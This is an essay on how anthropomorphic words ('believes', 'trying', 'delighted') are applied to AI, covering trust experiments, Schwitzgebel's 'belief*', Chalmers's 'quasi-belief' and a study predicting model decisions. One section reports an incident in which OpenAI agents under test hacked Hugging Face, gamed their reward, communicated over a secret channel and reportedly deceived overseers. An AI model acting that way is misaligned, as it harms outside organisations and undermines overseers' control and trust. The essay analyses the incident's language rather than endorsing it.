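In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), including Bender, tested how anthropomorphic descriptions affect trust with 954 people. The researchers invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two legal advisers, and wrote an anthropomorphic and a plain description of each product. Every participant saw one product in each pair described anthropomorphically and the other plainly, assigned at random. The researchers then asked participants one or both of these questions: which product they would trust more for their own use, and which would give its users better output. If the wording made no difference, participants should have chosen each style about half the time.

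Overall, participants were no more likely to choose the anthropomorphic descriptions, but the result for mental terms is less clear. In the first of the two studies, participants chose descriptions that presented a product as a thinker, with words like "know" and "decide", in 363 of 642 choices about personal trust (57%). Chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.001). However, the product could matter more than the wording. Participants preferred a recommender system called re-Commender to its rival IntelliTrade by 212 to 111 across both wordings. Inie and colleagues conclude that the type of product, combined with the kind of anthropomorphic language, had more influence than anthropomorphic language as such.

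This is evidence against a simple claim that mental terms make people trust a product. But the participants had read only a few lines about fictional products, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen after months of use. Trusting a product also differs from misunderstanding it, since two people might trust a shopping assistant equally while only one mistakenly expects it to remember her shoe size.

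Blame was the subject of another experiment. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, had 122 American students read about a program called Dr. A.I. that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold, after which several people went to hospital and one died. In one version, Dr. A.I. "tried" to give accurate advice based on what it "knew" about users, and it "made an error". The other version presented it as something a company had designed, working from the company's data. The students rated responsibility on a scale from 1 to 100, with these average results:

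| Who was responsible | Dr. A.I. as agent (57 students) | Dr. A.I. as instrument (65 students) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The averages hardly differ, and the company's is slightly higher where the researchers expected it to be lower. Many ratings clustered at 0, 50 and 100, so Petersen and Almor considered averages a poor guide and used statistical models that took students' experience with AI into account. In these models, students with little experience held the AI more responsible when they read the agent version (p = 0.032). Students who read the agent version also held the company less responsible (p = 0.036), and this effect was stronger among those with more experience.

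That is weak support for the claim about responsibility. Both effects depend on the statistical model used, and most of the students had very little experience with AI. The two stories also differ in more than mental terms, because the instrument version states directly that the company created Dr. A.I., which may have reminded readers whom to blame. A better test of "knew" would mention the company in the same words in both stories and change only the verb.

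An earlier experiment, *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), found, as expected, that people held an AI more responsible for an artwork when it was described as an artist than when it was described as a tool that a human artist had used. But the two descriptions gave the AI entirely different roles in the story, so the experiment cannot show that a single "thinks" or "believes" would have the same effect.

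### Patel's agent civilizations

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. After investigators published two long reports, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the incident in an essay, "The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations". He described three civilizations of agents and compared two leading agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* picks out phrases such as "brave comrades" and the description of an AI as "delighted" by the "underground brotherhood" it had built.

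Some of Patel's language came from the agents themselves. Agents of this kind write out their reasoning before they act, and one log contained the words "Sacrifice rational." According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, the agents also called themselves a collective and sent some messages in capital letters.

Axios quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who objected that an agent only follows its code, like water running downhill. His comparison illustrates that a process can reach a result without feeling anything. But water behind a dam collects until it spills over, whereas an agent whose first method fails may try a different one, as the agent repairing the invoice program did. Knowing what result the agent is working towards helps one predict its next attempt. Seth also worried that Patel's wording could distract people from OpenAI's lax testing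 arrangements and lead some of them to conclude that agents are conscious and deserve legal rights.

Olson develops the point about responsibility in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, a column for Bloomberg, where she writes that OpenAI had noticed warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them. This is easy to forget in a story about conspiring agents. She prefers OpenAI's own explanation, which refers to extreme persistence, unauthorized communication and "reward hacking" (getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend). Bender and Inie might still question some of these words, such as "communication". Olson herself begins by saying that the agents "deceived their human overseers", and later counts herself among those who need to be more careful about such language.

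Patel defended his wording in an addendum, saying he would call an alien species a civilization if over a thousand of its members set up a secret channel and organised to pursue shared goals. He saw no value in avoiding words for intention, motivation and collaboration when the behaviour made so little sense without them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who had helped research the essay, told Axios that it was extremely hard to describe the incident without anthropomorphic language.

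Goedecke makes a more practical case in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, drawing on Dennett's intentional stance. He argues that thinking of the agents as broadly human-like could help people make sense of their cooperation, their division into planners and executors, and the refusal of some to take part. People who thought of them as ordinary programs would need a new explanation for each behavior.

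Goedecke explains the behaviour after it happened, which weakens this argument. People may cooperate or refuse to, and may sacrifice or save themselves, so "human-like" would have fitted many other outcomes too. To show that human terms predict better, their defenders would have to write down predictions in advance and count how many came true, as researchers have begun to do for "belief".

Goedecke also denies that describing the agents in human terms excuses OpenAI. If a group of overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face, he says, OpenAI would still be to blame, even though interns have minds. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that responsibility must pass from a company to its agent if the agent has goals. But Olson is mainly concerned with what readers notice, and readers may overlook a company's failures even if nobody has argued that the company is innocent.

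The literary theorist Leif Weatherby thinks we should stop arguing about whether AI is human-like. Robots for the Rest of Us summarises his book *Language Machines* as arguing that language models produce meaningful language without minds or intentions, so language must require neither. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also deny that models have the relevant intentions, but they conclude that the output has no literal meaning. On Weatherby's view, "Sacrifice rational" can be meaningful even if whatever produced it doesn't value its own existence. This helps explain the agents' messages, but an account of language alone doesn't explain why they also broke into another organisation's servers.

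In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi try to explain both the agents' words and their actions. They compare models to the traditional singers who performed epics by recombining stock heroes, fights and phrases instead of reciting a fixed text. An agent can also act out its story. If Farrell and Shalizi are right, the heroic tone of the logs is unsurprising, because people have written many stories about comrades who die for a cause. Goedecke could welcome this explanation, since he thinks that anyone who expects a program trained on human writing to act like a human already agrees with him.

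### One sentence in three wordings

The following sentences describe the break-in in three ways. None of them is a quotation.

- **Narrative:** "Loyal to their secret brotherhood, 700 brave comrades marched on Hugging Face."
- **Mental terms used sparingly:** "About 700 OpenAI agents, trying to score well in a test, worked together to break into Hugging Face."
- **No mental terms:** "OpenAI ran a test in which about 700 of its automated systems exchanged text and issued commands that gave access to Hugging Face's servers."

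The narrative version adds loyalty and courage but leaves out OpenAI and the test. A reader who knew only this version would look to the agents' characters for the cause of the break-in.

The version with "trying" gives a purpose, from which a reader can infer that the agents had no quarrel with Hugging Face and might have gone elsewhere if another site had seemed more useful. The purpose could be wrong, but investigators can compare it with what the agents wrote and did. The words "worked together" also indicate that the agents' actions were connected.

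The version without mental terms makes clear that OpenAI ran the test, and people who disagree about machine minds could all accept it. But it leaves out the purpose, so it would also be true if a fault had made 700 systems issue the same commands by accident. A writer could supply much of the missing explanation by adding that OpenAI had trained the systems to produce output that scores highly, though the sentence would be longer.

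A writer can name the company and still use the word "trying", as in "OpenAI tested its agents without proper safeguards, and about 700 of them, trying to score well, worked together to break into Hugging Face." This sentence includes both the failure that Olson wants readers to remember and the purpose that Goedecke finds useful. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, would prefer the dry style of an air-crash report. Such reports often describe what a pilot was trying to do without calling the pilot brave.

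### Goals and beliefs, delight and brotherhood

In an addendum, Patel defends words for intention, motivation and collaboration. This doesn't justify "delighted", because the evidence for a feeling is different.

Researchers can test whether an agent has a goal, meaning a result it works towards, by changing its circumstances. They could block one method in a closed test and see whether it finds another, or make the score worthless and see whether it stops. They can test for a belief similarly, by telling the agent that the test has ended. If it abandons its plan, it seems to have taken the message to be true. Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness will object to the word, but can still accept the prediction about how the agent will behave.

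"Delighted" is harder to test. When a person is delighted, we expect her to show it in what she says and does, and we assume she feels something. The agents' capital letters resemble the outward signs. But people often write in capitals when excited, and a model trained on their messages may do the same after a discovery whether or not it feels anything. One could define delight by its effects alone, perhaps as a tendency to continue with whatever has just succeeded, but few readers of Patel's essay would understand the word that way. A writer who meant only this could say that the agent kept doing what had worked.

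"Brotherhood" also suggests affection, but part of its meaning is that brothers help each other even when they gain nothing by it. Researchers could test for this by giving an agent a choice between keeping another agent running and improving the group's score. If it always chose the score, the agents would be cooperating for a result, which "worked together" already describes.

The word "sacrificed" doesn't always imply feeling. A chess program sacrifices a knight when it gives up the piece for a better position, and no one thinks the program regrets the loss. An agent that accepts being shut down so that others can continue sacrifices itself in roughly this sense. According to Olson, Patel also treats the shutdown as a form of death, which suggests that the agent was alive.

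## Two new terms, belief* and quasi-belief

Two philosophers have coined terms for the part of the meaning of "believes" that is not in dispute, so that writers need neither defend the word nor give it up. Eric Schwitzgebel uses "belief*", with an asterisk, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, and Chalmers uses "quasi-belief". With either term, people can discuss what a chatbot takes to be the capital of France without first agreeing on whether it has a mind.

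### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Schwitzgebel, of the University of California, Riverside, holds that to believe something is to be disposed to behave, feel and think in certain ways. His main example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. A woman who believes this will say so if asked, won't buy a pair, and feels revolted when she sees them. If a friend starts wearing them, she concludes that the friend has poor taste. She may keep quiet if the friend is proud of the purchase, or even wear a pair herself to drive away an unwanted suitor. Neither counts against her having the belief, because someone who has it might well do the same.

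He compares beliefs with personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her seek company, but being an extravert is just having tendencies like this one. Anyone who had the same tendencies would be just as extraverted, even with a very different brain.

People sometimes have only part of the pattern. Schwitzgebel thinks most of us would hesitate to say that someone finds dungarees hideous if she avoided and criticised them but felt delighted whenever she saw a pair. He calls such mixtures in-between cases. A system without any experiences would have none of the feelings in the pattern, so it would be an in-between case at best, however closely its behaviour fit.

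Schwitzgebel expects researchers to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems have experiences, and he wants a word that people can use in the meantime. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how far apart researchers could be. Its statistical model combines evidence about a system with a person's confidence in rival theories of consciousness. For current language models, it gave probabilities of consciousness from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions. The team warns that these figures show how much the assumptions matter and do not establish a range for the real probability.

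### The schmelief argument

Schwitzgebel's account of belief does not refer to the believer's inner architecture, which puts him at odds with representationalists. He defends this with a thought experiment in which some people turn out to be built very differently inside, although they behave, feel and reason just as the rest of us do. If we reserved "belief" for people built like us, we would need another word for the others' states, such as "schmelief". Trina would then believe that plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan, who is built differently, would schmelieve it.

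Neither of them wants a pair as a birthday present, and we would want a word for what they have in common. Schwitzgebel suggests "lululieve". It would be more useful than the other two words for most purposes, because it describes what we usually want to know about people, and we could apply it to a new acquaintance without knowing how she is built. Speakers would end up using it. He concludes that this is what we meant by "believe" all along, or should have meant.

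We reserve some words for things with a particular inner make-up. Jewellers don't call pyrite gold, even though it looks like it. Pyrite shatters under a hammer and gold flattens, so even a buyer who cares only about how the metal behaves has a reason to ask what it is made of. Schwitzgebel's example removes that reason by stipulating that Trina and Jordan are alike in everything they would do, feel and infer. Nobody knows this much about a real chatbot, so its internal structure may be good evidence of how it will handle an unusual request. That is a reason to study the structure, but not to define belief by it.

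The same argument can be made against Schwitzgebel's own view that experience matters. Suppose that Trina has experiences and a robot has none, but both behave like someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous. Anyone who wanted to predict their behaviour would again want a word for what they share. Schwitzgebel answers that we also care about what people feel, so a word that ignored experience would leave out something we want to know. This is convincing when we are talking about a friend, but less so when we are talking about a robot that fetches pills, and he admits that insisting on consciousness may soon look old-fashioned.

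### Five conditions for belief*

A system has a belief* if it has the right dispositions to behave, along with any dispositions to reason that can be described in terms of behaviour. Experience is not required. Schwitzgebel lists five conditions for language models, which come to this for the belief* that Paris is the capital of France:

1. When someone asks for the capital of France, the model consistently answers Paris.
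2. It often relies on the fact when writing about something else, such as which river flows through the French capital.
3. It rarely denies the fact, writes as if it didn't know it, or denies something that obviously follows from it.
4. When the fact, together with its other beliefs*, obviously implies something that matters to what it is about to write, it usually writes that too, or enters a state that makes it easier to write later.
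5. These tendencies are fairly stable unless the model receives new evidence that Paris is not the capital.

Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves words such as "consistently" and "rarely" vague. He thinks an attribution of belief* only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand. The imaginary Canberra chatbot seems to meet the first two conditions. It is doubtful that it meets the fifth, because it often withdrew its answer when users merely insisted. A travel agent who wants to know where the chatbot will send tourists can reasonably say it believes* that Canberra is the capital. A teacher who wants it to correct stubborn pupils should be more careful about saying so.

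Schwitzgebel tested language models in early 2025. He found that they were very stable on common knowledge, such as the capital of France, and drew the right inferences from it, so he credited them with that belief*. But he thought they generally failed the conditions. On 11 March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron. It then explained that manganese is number 25, so the element must be number 27, which it again said was iron. Finally, it listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt. On other occasions, it simply got the question right or wrong. The model may have believed* that cobalt is number 27 without having any settled belief* about which element is two places to the right of manganese.

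When Schwitzgebel asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs, it sometimes chose waffles, sometimes chose eggs and sometimes declined to answer until he pressed it. He doubts that it had a belief* on the matter. This failure differs from that of a chemistry student who contradicts herself about manganese, because she has made a mistake, whereas nobody needs a settled view about waffles. A person whose answer depends on what she ate yesterday also lacks a firm opinion, but her reasoning is sound.

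Both models are now old, and Schwitzgebel wrote that the situation was changing fast. His results show how to apply the conditions, but they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. If a newer model always answered cobalt, that would satisfy only the first condition. A researcher would also have to check whether the model used the fact in other chemistry problems and kept its answer when a user objected without giving a reason.

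### Dropping the asterisk

Schwitzgebel thinks it will be practically unavoidable to talk about the beliefs of robots that share our rooms and pavements. He imagines a nurse's assistant robot that keeps a patient's pills in a certain drawer. If someone secretly moves the pills, the robot will go to the old drawer when the next dose is due, and we will naturally explain this by saying the robot thinks they are still there. A sophisticated robot will also tell people that the pills are in that drawer. When it finds the drawer empty, it will ask whether anyone has moved them, or call for help, instead of offering the patient an empty hand.

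The nurses will probably say "believe" rather than "believe*". Schwitzgebel predicts that people will use the old words loosely until the extended use becomes the literal meaning, and that asking whether the robot really believes anything will then seem like a philosopher's quibble. He is predicting a change in the word "belief", which is why his title puts "Believe" in quotation marks. In present-day English, the robot would be an in-between believer at best, even though it would be a perfect example of a believer*. People who still cared about the difference would need other words for it.

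The word "computer" has changed in a similar way. It used to mean a person who did calculations, and now it applies literally to a laptop. But that change probably misled few people, because they didn't expect a calculating machine to live like a person. While "believes" is changing, someone who says a robot believes something may mean only belief*, and listeners may think the claim is that the robot has experiences. The asterisk would prevent this misunderstanding, but Schwitzgebel expects people to drop it.

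### What Chalmers means by quasi-belief

Chalmers starts from interpretationism, the view that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that a rational believer's beliefs would explain. He notes that most philosophers reject this view because they don't think the right behaviour is enough for belief. He therefore keeps the definition but applies it to a new word, "quasi-belief". To quasi-believe something, a system only has to be "behaviorally interpretable as believing" it (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*), under an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Chalmers defines quasi-desire in the same way.

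The definition is a stipulation, so it cannot be false, but it could be useless. Chalmers thinks it is useful for explaining behaviour. If a model quasi-desires to be as helpful as possible and quasi-believes that a certain solution would be the most helpful, then other things being equal it will give that solution. Dennett had earlier defined the term "intentional system" in a similar way. As Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), whether something counts as an intentional system depends on how well the intentional stance works on it, not on whether it really has beliefs.

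Belief* and quasi-belief can differ. If the Canberra chatbot says "Sydney" because it quasi-desires to please the user, it can still quasi-believe that the capital is Canberra. It is less clear that it still believes* this, because it has produced the kind of text that should be rare under the third condition. Schwitzgebel could excuse this as he excuses the woman who is polite about her friend's dungarees. But the more retractions he excuses by appealing to the system's quasi-desires, the closer belief* comes to quasi-belief.

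### Which thing holds the quasi-belief

Chalmers thinks that users talk to a thread, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. A thread is a series of conversational turns, each linked to the previous one because whichever machine handles it receives the conversation so far.

Suppose a user mentions in her first message that she is a vegetarian. When she asks for a dinner recipe in her fourth message, a different machine, in another city, generates one without meat. The thread quasi-believes that she is a vegetarian. The model as a whole does not, since it is recommending meat dishes to other users at the same time. The machine that handled her first message may not either, since it may now be working on another user's request.

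Chalmers draws a parallel with the television series *Severance*, in which employees' memories of work and home are kept apart, so that two selves share one body. He also compares a thread to an Amazon shopping cart, according to *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*. The cart depends on machines around the world, yet a shopper can put a book in it and find it there later. Chalmers has since refined his view. Chandaria and colleagues report that by 2026 he spoke of threads when a product switches between models, and otherwise of "virtual instances", which run on changing hardware and can persist across conversations.

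The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. He compares a chatbot to a medical practice where the patient sees a different doctor at every appointment. However detailed one doctor's notes are, the next doctor is still a different person. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* replies that doctors bring much more to an appointment than the notes, such as the effects of their morning coffee, whereas a model has only its weights and the text. Birch's comparison is a good warning to users who imagine that a friend is waiting for them, but it is a weaker objection to quasi-beliefs. "The practice knows I'm allergic to penicillin" can be true because every doctor reads the notes, even if none remembers the patient.

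Another problem, which Congdon raises, is that telling a model to play a villain instantly reverses its quasi-beliefs. He doubts that the concept is of much use if a single prompt can do this. On Chalmers's view, the thread continues through the role-play because the conversation does. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) instead attributes minds to the characters that emerge in a conversation. It compares them to characters in a game of Dungeons & Dragons, which two players sustain by keeping track of what is in each other's minds. The villain could then have beliefs that the assistant lacks. One way to decide between these descriptions is to end the role-play and see whether the assistant's earlier answers return. If they do, it is simpler to say that the thread was playing a part, as an actor plays a murderer.

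Chalmers's general reply to worries about unstable behaviour is that a core of consistency is enough for interpretation to work. He accepts that models lack quasi-beliefs on subjects where they are too inconsistent. For example, a thread could quasi-believe that Paris is the capital of France but have no quasi-belief about waffles.

### Vacuum cleaners and ELIZA

Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. A Roomba robot vacuum with a map has them, since we can interpret it as believing that the flat has a certain shape and wanting to cover the floor. Congdon adds that ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user, and he feels that ELIZA differs from a language model in more than degree. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita similarly complains that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems.

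The definition does exclude some things, such as apples. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) notes that interpretationists attribute beliefs to people but not to apples, because beliefs help explain what people do but not what apples do. DeVita's complaint is also weaker against Chalmers, who does not claim that a quasi-belief is a mental state. Including the Roomba is harmless as long as nobody considers it impressive that a chatbot has quasi-beliefs too.

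Saying that a system has quasi-beliefs therefore tells us little until we know which ones it has and what it does with them. A Roomba's quasi-beliefs are about floors and affect only where it goes. ELIZA could turn a remark about the user's mother into a question about her, but it couldn't use the remark to suggest a birthday present. Belief* requires more. A program that only prints "Paris" whenever someone types "capital of France" meets the first of Schwitzgebel's conditions but not the second.

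### What "quasi-" suggests

Chalmers's definition of "quasi-belief" leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are genuine beliefs, and in the abstract for a May 2026 talk he describes the systems as "at least quasi-agents". Other writers use the prefix to deny that chatbots literally do something. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) describes philosophers who think that chatbots cannot literally assert anything, but that their output might count as "quasi-assertion" or "quasi-testimony". A reader who knows that work could easily take "quasi-belief" as a polite denial that the systems have beliefs.

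The problem would remain even if nobody else used the prefix, because choosing a weaker word often suggests that the stronger one is false. By Chalmers's definition, a woman who thinks her pot is full normally also quasi-believes it. But if her husband said she quasi-believes it, people would wonder what was wrong with her. The asterisk has fewer associations, but it disappears when someone reads the sentence aloud. Writers can avoid most of the confusion by saying "at least quasi-believes", or by explaining once that the term also applies to people.

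### Postponing the question of real belief

Congdon also objects that we will eventually have to find out whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. He is right for some purposes. If a company wanted to know whether deleting a thread would frustrate a real desire, learning that the thread had quasi-desires would not help, since a Roomba has those too.

Other questions don't depend on the answer. Suppose a coding agent keeps using Windows commands on a Linux machine. The programmer needs to know whether it is wrong about which system it is on or is deliberately writing code for someone else's computer. Saying that the agent quasi-believes it is on Windows gives her the first explanation, which she can test by telling the agent which system it is using. The fix would be the same if she learned that the agent really believed it was on Windows.

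It is a mistake to argue from a quasi-belief to a conclusion that requires a real belief. For example, a lawyer might argue that a chatbot is to blame because it quasi-believed its advice was dangerous and gave it anyway. Blame seems to require more than being interpretable as having a belief, and the prefix "quasi-" makes this gap in the argument easier to notice.

### When plain "believes" is enough

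A new term is most useful when readers would otherwise argue about the word "believes". Priya and Daniel, who disagreed about whether the Canberra chatbot believes anything, could both accept that it quasi-believes that Canberra is the capital and move on to whether it can address a parcel correctly. A new term also helps in a paper that compares models with people, where readers might take "believes" as a claim about experience. The writer can define the term once and then use "believes" for the rest of the paper, deliberately dropping Schwitzgebel's asterisk.

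If a programmer tells a colleague that the agent thought the fault was in the leap-year rule, neither is likely to wonder about the agent's feelings, and "quasi-thought" would only slow them down. The new terms also don't supply the warnings that Shanahan asks for. "ChatGPT thinks the shop is open, but it hasn't checked" is more helpful than "ChatGPT quasi-believes that the shop is open".

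## A test of whether attributing beliefs predicts what a model will do

*A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a January 2026 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a speaker who mentions language models' "reported beliefs" and a listener who asks why the talk must use the word "beliefs". The speaker answers that the research is about how models make decisions, and that beliefs help to work out what counts as a good result for the models. Jessica, who posted the exchange, explains in the comments that decision theorists conventionally call an agent's stated probabilities its beliefs. She has never seen anyone object when the agent is an idealised rational one. Gelman comments that he isn't sure what people mean by human beliefs either.

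The speaker could have avoided the argument by stipulating what "beliefs" means. *BASIL* (2025) uses the word for the probabilities that models state when researchers ask for them, and makes no assumption about inner states. But a stated probability may be unrelated to anything else the model does. If a model says that rain is 20% likely and then tells everyone to cancel the picnic, the stated probability is little help in predicting its advice. The speaker used the word to help explain decisions, and researchers can check whether it does.

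### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, carried out such a check. They asked whether an observer who attributes a degree of belief to a model can predict answers she hasn't seen yet. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a patient's profile from an American health survey. One patient is a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure. Does he have chronic kidney disease?
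- **Werewolf.** In this game, players with secret roles try to find the werewolves among them by talking and voting. The model reads what one player has seen so far. Is a certain other player, such as Jamie, a werewolf?
- **Social science experiments.** The model reads what people saw in each of two versions of a survey. Will the average response be higher in version A?

Each case centers on a claim that is either true or false, and the model can't look up which. Smolin and Wilder asked the model 16 questions about each case, including the full description each time. Three questions are about how likely the claim is to be true. The model answers with a number, with a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or by choosing a range of probabilities. In the other 13, the model makes a decision, such as whether to screen the patient or vote against Jamie.

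Twelve of the decisions are variations on one choice. The model may read that it should screen the man if the probability that he has the disease is at least 33%. It may instead read about a bet that gains two points if he has the disease and loses one if he doesn't. If p is the probability that he has it, the average gain from accepting is:

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

This is above zero only if p is more than a third. In the remaining version, the penalty for failing to screen a sick patient is twice the penalty for screening a healthy one. The average penalty is then 2p for not screening and 1 − p for screening. Screening has the lower penalty when 2p is greater than 1 − p, which again means p is more than a third.

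A model that thinks the man has a 40% chance of being ill should say yes in all three versions, and one that thinks he has a 25% chance should say no in all three. Smolin and Wilder also used thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%, with matching bets and costs. The versions are equivalent only for someone who judges a choice by its average result. A cautious person might turn down a bet that would pay off on average, so answering the versions differently isn't always a mistake.

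### One hidden number for each case

Smolin and Wilder suppose that all of a model's answers about a case depend on one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief that the fact is true, for example that the man has kidney disease. They infer z from the model's answers rather than reading it from the network, much as an examiner infers how good a pupil is at algebra from the problems she gets right.

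For each decision, they assume that the chance of a yes (a = 1) depends on z in this way:

logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β · logit(z)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, log[p / (1 − p)]. It is zero at 50% and rises with the probability. α measures how readily the model says yes to that question, and β measures how strongly its answer depends on z. Because β is always positive, a higher z makes a yes more likely. The model's decision threshold is the point where logit(z) equals −α/β, at which yes and no are equally likely. When the model states a probability, Smolin and Wilder treat the figure as an imprecise reading of z.

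These restrictions make the test informative. If z could affect each answer in any way, a single number could encode any behaviour, and a good fit would show nothing. The restrictions also answer Wilder's worry about strange beliefs, since under them a higher degree of belief can't make the model less willing to screen a patient.

To illustrate the predictions with invented numbers, suppose that z for a patient can only be 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5, each equally likely at the start. Suppose also that earlier cases have shown that β is 2 for all three questions below, and that α is 2.77 for the first and 1.39 for the other two. When z is 0.5, logit(z) is 0, so the logit for screening at the 33% threshold is 1.39, which means odds of 4 to 1, or a chance of 80%. The other figures come from the same formula.

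| z | Screens if told to do so at 20% | Screens if told to do so at 33% | Accepts the 2:1 bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 80% | 80% |

Before seeing any answers, an observer would average the last column and give the model a 35% chance of accepting the bet. Now suppose it says yes to both screening questions. The chance of two yeses under each value of z is:

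z = 0.1: 0.16 × 0.05 ≈ 0.01
z = 0.2: 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10
z = 0.5: 0.94 × 0.80 ≈ 0.75

These add up to 0.86, so the observer should now consider the three values 1%, 12% and 87% likely. Her new prediction for the bet is:

0.01 × 0.05 + 0.12 × 0.20 + 0.87 × 0.80 ≈ 0.72

If the model had answered no to both questions, the same calculation would have given about 10%. In the real study, z can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and Smolin and Wilder estimated α, β and the starting probabilities from the training cases. Neither using two hidden numbers per case nor replacing the formula with more flexible curves noticeably improved the predictions.

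### Strong and weak models

Smolin and Wilder set aside a fifth of the cases for testing. In these, they inferred z from a model's three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. The score for predicting a decision such as screening is how often the prediction was higher for a patient the model chose to screen than for one it didn't. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect predictions would score 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower.

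In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder estimated how a model decides from two versions of the choice, such as thresholds and costs, and predicted its answers to the third. They also used decisions in two domains to predict those in the third. For example, an observer who had learned how a model decides about patients and experiments would have to infer z from some of its Werewolf decisions and predict the rest. The ranking scores stayed close to 1 for the most capable models, even when both the version and the domain were new, but the predictions became significantly less accurate for weaker models.

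This helps exclude the possibility that z only measures how unhealthy a patient sounds, which could happen because every question about him contains the same profile. Such a measure would be enough to predict which patients a model is more willing to screen, but it would not explain why the same rule, relating z to the odds in a bet, also predicts votes against Jamie. In the strongest models, z behaves much more like a probability.

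Observers may not need to ask 16 questions. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power above chance that all the other answers gave together. Asking such a model how likely something is therefore tells us a lot about what it will do in these tasks, though asking a weak model tells us much less.

Weak models also responded to how the choice was worded. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same choice in another version, so a model might call an event 60% likely and still refuse a 2:1 bet on it. In the strongest models, these differences largely disappeared, and the models' thresholds came close to the ones in the instructions. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models can still have degrees of belief, because their answers in every version rise and fall with z, but that they may not hold these beliefs as probabilities.

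That suggestion makes it easier to excuse contradictions, since a different α for each wording can account for them. But an observer then has to learn each wording separately, which is why Smolin and Wilder's predictions for a version they hadn't used before were worse for the weak models. A description of a model's beliefs that needs a new adjustment for every question is not much shorter than a list of the model's answers.

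Every prompt asked the model to reason before answering, so a strong model may simply write down an estimate, such as 25%, and compare it with the threshold. This would explain much of its consistency. It wouldn't make the predictions worse, but the model might not reach the same estimate again.

### Different reasoning, different beliefs

Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases in each domain without yet asking for a probability. Each model produced five separate lines of reasoning per case. The researchers then asked for a probability five times after each one.

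About half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case depended on the line of reasoning that preceded the answer. For example, reasoning that emphasises that the man is 70 might lead to answers of around 25%, while reasoning that emphasises his normal blood pressure might lead to answers of around 12%. Answers that follow the same line of reasoning still differ a little, but less than the two groups differ from each other.

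"DeepSeek thinks he probably isn't ill" may therefore be true of the model in general, while "it puts his risk at 25%" is true only of one instance. Smolin and Wilder could still predict some of an instance's decisions from answers that followed different reasoning, but answers that followed the same reasoning usually worked better, sometimes much better. This gives some support to Chalmers's idea of crediting quasi-beliefs to a thread, since the thread contains the reasoning. The results also show that threads of the same model have a lot in common, as we would expect if much of what they contain about kidneys comes from training.

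### Bets against stated confidence

Earlier experiments found models less consistent. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely various future events were. They then showed the models the odds from a prediction market and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. No model bet on the side its stated confidence favoured more than 79% of the time in any setup, and the GPT models often bet against that side more than half the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had bet perfectly on a coin toss, so they could do the arithmetic in a simple case.

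Some of these bets may reflect a common mistake about betting rather than a missing belief. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely should bet against it if the market's odds imply a 90% chance, because those odds are too high. A model that bet on the event anyway would be acting on its belief that the event will probably happen, but Pal and colleagues' measure would count the bet as inconsistent. The coin toss doesn't show whether models make this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

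In one of their other two experiments, neither of which involved market odds, models could search for the answer to a trivia question if they were unsure. They tended to search more when their confidence was low, but the connection was only moderate, and almost absent for some models. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models sometimes gave up answers they were confident in and defended answers they were unsure of. The Canberra chatbot's retractions would be worrying in the same way if it had been confident in its answers.

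Pal and colleagues think two explanations are plausible. The methods for measuring confidence may be poor, or models may have no fixed confidence that they use in all these situations. Smolin and Wilder's approach helps with the first problem because it infers z from many answers instead of one. Their results also suggest that the gap narrows as models improve, and the models Pal and colleagues studied are now old.

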